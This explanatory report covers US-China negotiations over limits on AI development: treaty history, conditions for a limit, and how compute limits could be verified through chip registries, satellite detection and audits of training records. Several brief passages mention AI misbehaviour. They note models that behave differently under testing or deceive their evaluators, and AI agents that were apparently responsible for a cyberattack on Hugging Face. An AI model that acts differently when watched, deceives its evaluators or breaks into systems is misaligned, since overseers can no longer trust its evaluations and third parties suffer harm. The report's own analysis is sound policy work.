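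Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on large warships, which spies and newspapers could count while shipyards were building them, but refused inspections of its land and air forces because it did not want France to find out how weak they were. Iraq in the 1990s is a more worrying example. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes, which he planned to resume once sanctions ended, but he still obstructed inspectors. They wanted to see his palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated their teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

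AI has most of the features that make this problem worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most difficult when a banned activity looks like a civilian one and takes place near other secrets. A data centre training a banned model looks much like one serving customers, and it may hold model weights worth stealing. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be riskier for a secretive government, which has more to lose from foreign visitors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states don't want to lose valuable civilian uses when they restrict a military technology. With AI, those uses are a large part of what governments are competing for.

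Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, puts more weight on the bargaining that comes before enforcement, when two states have to choose an agreement and usually disagree about which. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other later for breaking an agreement. Fearon showed that a long future also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will matter for longer. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a related point about present-day talks, that enforcement only becomes a concern once both sides are seriously open to a deal.

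Leaders must also get their agreements accepted at home. Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game played at two tables, one with foreigners and one with domestic groups. A country's "win-set", in his terms, is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. This applies outside democracies too. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Putnam also distinguished a state that chooses to break its word from one whose leader wants to keep it but cannot win enough support at home.

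### Two Cold War cases

The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years trying to ban all nuclear tests and failed. By 1963, according to Fearon, they disagreed mainly about how many on-site inspections the Soviets would accept and how inspectors would carry them out. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would spy. When an American diplomat denied it, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese. The two governments settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests and banned all other tests, which each side could detect without on-site inspections.

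All three theories fit this failure, so it does little to show which is best. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the treaty left out underground tests, which seemed to require inspectors to verify. Fearon's explains why the two sides could haggle for years over the number of inspections. Putnam's fits because American senators demanded inspections for a full ban, so President John F. Kennedy had little freedom to accept one without them.

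The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better test because its negotiators failed at first and later succeeded. The treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles that satellites could not count reliably because they were small and carried on mobile launchers. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

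When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators looked for a narrower method. The United States proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they thought inspectors would detect enough. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected to inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

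This supports Coe and Vaynman, who add that verification delayed the treaty even after the two sides had settled what to limit. Fearon's theory, which puts bargaining over terms first, fits less well. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in March 1985, and a different Soviet leader might have listened to the generals. According to New Books Network's summary (2026) of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

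### Six conditions for a limit

Together, the game and the theories suggest six conditions for a limit on AI development. The figures in the table are for r = 0.02, with one factor changed at a time.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Shared belief in the danger | A government that puts r below 0.10 will cheat unless it expects to be caught |
| Tolerable relative gains | If the agreement is worth 70 to one country and 30 to the other, the second will cheat unless q is at least 0.86 |
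| Detectable cheating | If q is below 0.57, both countries gain by cheating |
| Credible response | If a country that is caught keeps a head start worth 40 instead of 20, q must be at least 0.80 |
| Domestic consent | A country may break an agreement that its leader wanted to keep, so its rival has less reason to trust it |
| Coverage of third countries | If there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider wins and leaves both with nothing, q must be at least 0.71 |

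In late 2026, the two governments did not share a belief in the danger. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but a Chinese state think tank that tests models considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. Siddiqui and colleagues found overlap between the two countries' documents, but this does not show that the governments share this belief, because both can list the same risk and disagree widely about how likely it is.

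Agreement also depends on the kind of danger. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) writes that Anthropic's Mythos model made people in China worry about the country's cyber defences and feel more urgency about building something comparable. A danger that comes from the rival having a model first is a reason to race. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and another contributor suggested starting with checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Both governments could want such measures without wanting to limit their own developers.

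Relative gains were a larger obstacle. A ceiling on training would have to let China catch up or keep it behind, and each outcome was unacceptable to one side. Fearon argues that threats of retaliation may not help, because if an agreement makes one country stronger, the other may later be too weak to punish it. He adds that this should block an agreement only if the two cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the existing balance. Washington and Beijing had no obvious way to do that, partly because they disagreed about where the balance was heading. One contributor to ChinaFile thought the American lead was widening, while many Chinese officials and companies assumed they could close it.

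In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon interprets the early arms race as a contest in which each side accepted the expense of arming while it held out for better terms. Trump's talk of winning AI follows much the same reasoning, as does the Chinese suspicion that the United States wants limits only to stay ahead.

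Neither government had agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, so each could detect cheating only through ordinary intelligence gathering. That could change quickly if someone found a better way to detect it. Coe and Vaynman note that a 1964 proposal to freeze the number of missiles failed, while a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. A very large training run needs a very large data centre, which observers can look for. A small team that had found a way to do more with fewer chips would be much harder to detect.

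The response to cheating was more credible than most of the other conditions, because each country would want to race again once it knew the other was racing. But it might not act in time. NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this view some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not leave until 2019. That delay was long for nuclear policy and would be far too long for AI, where a lead of half a year seems important.

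An agreement to limit AI needs domestic approval, which was missing in the United States while Trump opposed any limit. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, more than either party has alone. The president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it, just as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. It is harder to tell what would win approval in China. Xi would not need a meaningful vote, but the armed forces, the ministries that promote industry and the largest AI developers would all have to carry out a limit that went against some of their interests.

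Third countries were less of a problem for an AI agreement than for many weapons agreements, since the United States and China had most of the leading developers and only a few companies could make advanced chips. But Chinese companies were already renting chips in Southeast Asia, so an agreement would have to cover data centres in countries that had not negotiated it. Countries outside an agreement can also undermine it even when its members comply. Trump justified leaving the INF Treaty partly by pointing out that China had never joined and was free to build the banned missiles.

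None of the six conditions was fully met, and relative gains and domestic consent looked furthest from being met. Some conditions are easier to change than others. A serious accident or a new president could alter beliefs in both capitals within days, while the distribution of chips and talent would take years to shift.

### A treaty to halt development

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances until developers could make them safely. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

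The agreement would cap the number of computing operations used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Governments would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

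The ban on research addresses a weakness of compute caps. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed cap allows increasingly capable models, and a cheater needs fewer chips to exceed the intended limit. But the ban would also be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they can't easily detect ideas shared in conversation, and investigating what researchers are working on would expose the kind of secrets that states refuse to reveal.

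The draft deals with detection and third countries. It offers less to a government that thinks the danger is small or expects to win, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. If r is as high as MIRI believes, the draft would be the most valuable of the three proposals, because only it would stop development by both countries. But it needs all six conditions, so for now it is more useful as a plan for after a crisis than as an opening position in talks.

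### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain rival states without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. Under their proposal, if one state made an aggressive attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to respond this way. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that the great powers are already in something like this position.

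In the game, the threat makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose a rival has a probability v of noticing the project and stopping it, which leaves the racer with nothing. When r is 0.02:

Value of racing alone = 90 × (1 − v)

This falls to 50 when v is about 0.44. If the rival has a 75 percent chance of noticing in time, sabotage must work about 59 percent of the time. A large intelligence agency may be able to achieve that, and a great advantage of the policy is that it needs no inspectors, no Senate vote and little trust.

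But the calculation assumes both sides know what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, whereas AI models improve gradually, and much of the progress happens inside companies. If Washington saw a new training run as routine and Beijing saw it as a bid for dominance, the threat of attack would cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Sabotage might also only delay a developer, since it can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

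Rival states could also mistake an accident for sabotage, a risk that was easier to overlook before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI needed several days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If American agents had accidentally broken into a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials who already expected sabotage would have had good reason to think the break-in was deliberate.

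Threats of sabotage also make inspection harder to accept. American inspectors who confirmed that China was keeping to a limit would also learn where its data centres were vulnerable, and American developers would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, covert action and limited strikes are among the harms that states suffer when they cannot reach an agreement. If the two governments relied on sabotage until they reached an agreement, they could make one less likely.

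### Safety measures in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible at present. His paper *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) suggests that each country should reduce the risks of its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two would help each other through official talks and, on less sensitive subjects, through unofficial ones. They could warn each other of new threats and share methods for testing whether a model can design pathogens or evade human control.

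He recognises that a method of testing for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Where technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

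Sheehan thinks experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and that this is useful evidence of what they might do, even if neither side trusts the other's stated intentions. Without that evidence, each government will probably assume the other is ignoring safety. In the game, such conversations could make a government somewhat more confident that its rival would keep a limit, though inspection would do much more. They also avoid most of the problem Armstrong and colleagues found, as long as the two sides discuss how they test models and not how capable their best ones are.

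Parallel measures could in one way make a limit harder to agree on. If better testing lowered r from 0.12 to 0.05, the value of racing alone would rise from 40 to 75, and a government that had been content to limit would prefer to race. This would matter little if models had really become that much safer, because a limit would be less necessary. The danger is that testing might reassure officials more than it reduced the actual risk.

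Sheehan also rejects any bargain in which China does more on safety in return for fewer American controls on chips. He argues that AI safety requires sustained effort, which a government would not make for the sake of a foreign concession. This argument is convincing for research and testing but less so for a ceiling on training, which a government can obey reluctantly if inspectors can count its chips. Ruling out the bargain would also remove one of the few things Washington could offer to make such a ceiling acceptable to Beijing.

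The proposal is so modest that the two governments have already done part of it. Two months after Sheehan published it, they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks, though the official accounts of their November summit do not mention shared testing methods. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly. But the INF negotiators needed seven years to get from their first talks to a signed treaty. If Washington and Beijing waited for parallel measures to fail before starting work on inspection, they could easily be too late.

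## How compliance with a limit could be checked

Inspectors can check a limit on AI development only if the limit covers something they can observe. Researchers have proposed limiting the compute used to train a model, the chips an organisation holds, a model's abilities at release, and certain kinds of research.

### What a limit could count

| Limit on | What an inspector could observe | What an inspector could miss |
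|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip logs, power use and the developer's record of the run | Training on unregistered chips |
| Chips held | Serial numbers, factory and sales records, data centres | What the chips are doing |
| Abilities at release | Test results | Models that the developer never releases |
| Kinds of research | Code, research plans, experiment logs and staff | Small experiments and private conversations |

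The most detailed proposals limit training compute, because governments can state the limit as a single number and using a lot of compute requires large buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another proposal above 10<sup>25</sup>, and the other two above 10<sup>27</sup>. The thresholds vary widely partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training compute.

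A limit on a model's abilities comes closer to what governments worry about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before deploying it widely. An inspector would have to confirm that the developer released the same model it had tested. The model might also behave differently while being tested. China's voluntary AI safety framework now lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express).

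Research is the hardest activity to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading open-weight models took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. Inspectors would have to rely on people and documents, and Scher lists 28 ways to do so, including resident auditors, rewards for whistleblowers, and AI programs that screen a company's code and report only likely violations. He guesses that making such research a crime would cut it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

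### Registering chips and finding data centres

Much of the work on checking a compute limit builds on a design that Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Under this design, a government or company that wants to prove its compliance keeps records, and an inspector checks a sample of them. The design covers specialised data-centre chips but not personal computers.

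The process starts with a register of chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips, so inspectors could count them as they left the production line. The register would list each chip's serial number and owner, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any chip that went missing. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations.

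Owners would then declare the data centres where they kept their chips, and the other country would look for undeclared ones in satellite images and electricity records. Its chances depend on how large a forbidden training run has to be. Take a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer that wants to reach it in 90 days. At full speed an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of full speed:

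10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 32,000 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue from MIRI's governance team, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 32,000 chips would draw about 42 MW. Other limits scale in proportion:

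| Limit in operations | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 420 MW |

A developer that took a year would need about a quarter as many chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have cooling towers that are unusual for buildings of their size, while a site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Data centres also use a steady amount of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, and a foreign inspector would need the local utility's records to see that pattern.

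So satellites could probably find the site of a training run that breaks a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, but could easily miss one that breaks the limit in MIRI's draft. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better than Clymer, though they would also face governments trying to hide their data centres.

### Inspecting the chips

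Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing from satellite images and electricity records. Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware (its built-in software) should save snapshots, at random moments, of the part of a model in the chip's memory. The owner would store the snapshots, and the chip would keep a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the snapshot that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot. An inspector who found a hash could demand the matching snapshot and ask which training run it came from.

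Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 32,000 of them to keep training a model for 90 days after it has passed the limit. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so nearly all 32,000 would hold evidence. If inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance that they miss all the guilty ones is:

(1 − 0.032)<sup>n</sup>

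Inspecting 71 chips out of a million would give a 90 percent chance of detection, well above the 57 percent needed to deter cheating in the two-choice game.

Smaller training runs take far more work to catch. Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would require about 232 inspectors to examine 232,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 20.2 million.

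The owner of a chip has unlimited time to defeat its security, so inspectors would also look for physical tampering. Owners who did not want foreigners in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. A harder problem is that scientists use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way for firmware to distinguish that work from AI training. He expects some chips would have to be exempt until somebody finds a way.

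### Matching a training run to its record

A snapshot is useful only if the inspector can trace it to a particular training run. Shavit's method, which adapts earlier research on proving who trained a model, would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer gives the inspector hashes of its data and settings, so that it cannot quietly change them later.
2. During training, it saves the model's parameters at regular intervals.
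3. Afterwards, the inspector picks a few intervals at random and repeats the training between one saved version and the next.
4. The inspector compares the results with the saved versions and with the snapshots from the chips.
5. If they match, the inspector works out from the record how much compute the run used.

By 2023 researchers had found ways to fake training records. Genuine records were also harder to confirm because small hardware variations slightly changed the results when the same training was repeated.

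Two papers from autumn 2026 report progress. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 additional steps and planted two false reports and one skipped step in the training record. An independent verifier repeated a random sample of steps and rejected the record. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. In tests on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals exactly.

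*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software meant to help scientists trust each other's results, which is a similar problem. The software records a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step and repeats only occasional steps. On a model of about 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19 percent and used at most 11 percent more memory.

Some Chinese models have about a thousand times as many parameters. Liu and Sharma also assume that a developer cannot forge the software that signs the records, which would be a risky assumption if a national intelligence agency were helping the developer. Even a perfect record of a declared run would not show whether the developer did a second run on undeclared chips.

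### Hidden sites and Chinese-made chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of verification. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further research could probably trace most of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain untraced. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 3 percent of that million if the chips were as fast as H100s.

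The proposed remedy is to combine sales records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers, and to inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Governments have long used most of these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. He also suggests offering whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. A Chinese engineer would probably risk much more than an American one by reporting a secret state project, so whistleblowing might reassure Beijing more than Washington.

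Tracking new chips is plausible because the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Huawei's growing production makes this harder, and the US government has no registry of Huawei's chips. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, where they could count chips and film key machines continuously, much as inspectors do at nuclear fuel plants. MIRI's draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The cameras already exist, but China would have to let foreigners inspect an industry that the United States has spent four years trying to hold back.

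American chips can also be hard to track. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally put their chips in one place because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data during training. Newer methods need much less communication, so the chips can be far apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

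Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer model to estimate what a well-funded developer could do with sites too small to require registration. In the model, the developer would waste much of its compute but could still exceed the thresholds in existing laws and in MIRI's draft. The estimate extrapolates from published experiments, most of them much smaller.

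Rahman recommends registering groups of chips according to their memory as well as their speed, tracking chip sales, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Governments could write the registration rule quickly, but it would cover many more sites, and inspectors might still be unable to prove that a site they found was part of a larger training run.

### Falling compute needs

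Governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit as training methods improved, and inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. MIRI's proposed ban on research might slow those improvements, but it is unclear by how much. More efficient chips would also make sites harder to find. MIRI's catalogue estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. After three years at that rate, the 42 MW run would need only about 10 MW, which is the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

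*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a pause can become unsustainable even if both countries begin by keeping their word. In its model, growing compute lets a country that secretly resumes development reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. In one illustrative case, the two countries can sustain their agreement for just under 19 months. A treaty would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the argument over its terms.

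### Commercial and military secrets

The records that would prove compliance, such as a model's weights and training data, are among the secrets that make states wary of inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how several kinds of AI agreement could be verified without exposing such secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would show each side that the other was following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

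Shavit's remedy is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer would load its records there, the cluster would repeat the selected parts of the training, and the inspector would learn only whether the run had passed. Nobody has built a trusted cluster for an international agreement, and Baker and colleagues list it among the unsolved tasks. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the equipment, which could be harder for China because American companies design most of the chips.

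War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that better monitoring can make this problem worse, because AI helps inspectors infer secrets from data that seemed harmless. It also argues that technology is unlikely to settle how much inspection is enough. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in 1963 and Washington wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. The article considers a more modest agreement in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance without capping them. This would make surprise less likely and require less of each side, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs.

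### What could be used now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get round these until researchers have made substantial progress. Some of the devices could be added to existing data centres, but insecure chips might have to be replaced, which would take years.

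If the United States and China agreed on a limit soon, they could declare their large data centres, watch each other's territory by satellite, admit inspectors and interview staff. These measures might be enough to check a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because a developer that broke it would usually need a large site or many small ones, but they would not be enough for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

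By early December 2026 neither government had publicly endorsed a system for verifying limits on AI development, and there was no clear public sign that either was paying for one. In their guest post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging Washington to speed up work on verification technology. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The closest item on the official agenda was the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had hoped for in Shenzhen.

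Each government has some of the powers it would need to check compliance at home. Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, though they would have to persuade Washington that they were using that power honestly. In the United States, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which is meant to enforce American export controls by requiring a way to track the location of exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* notes that the Senate's defence bill includes a companion version. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its chips, so they would be unlikely to trust a tracker that Washington imposed.
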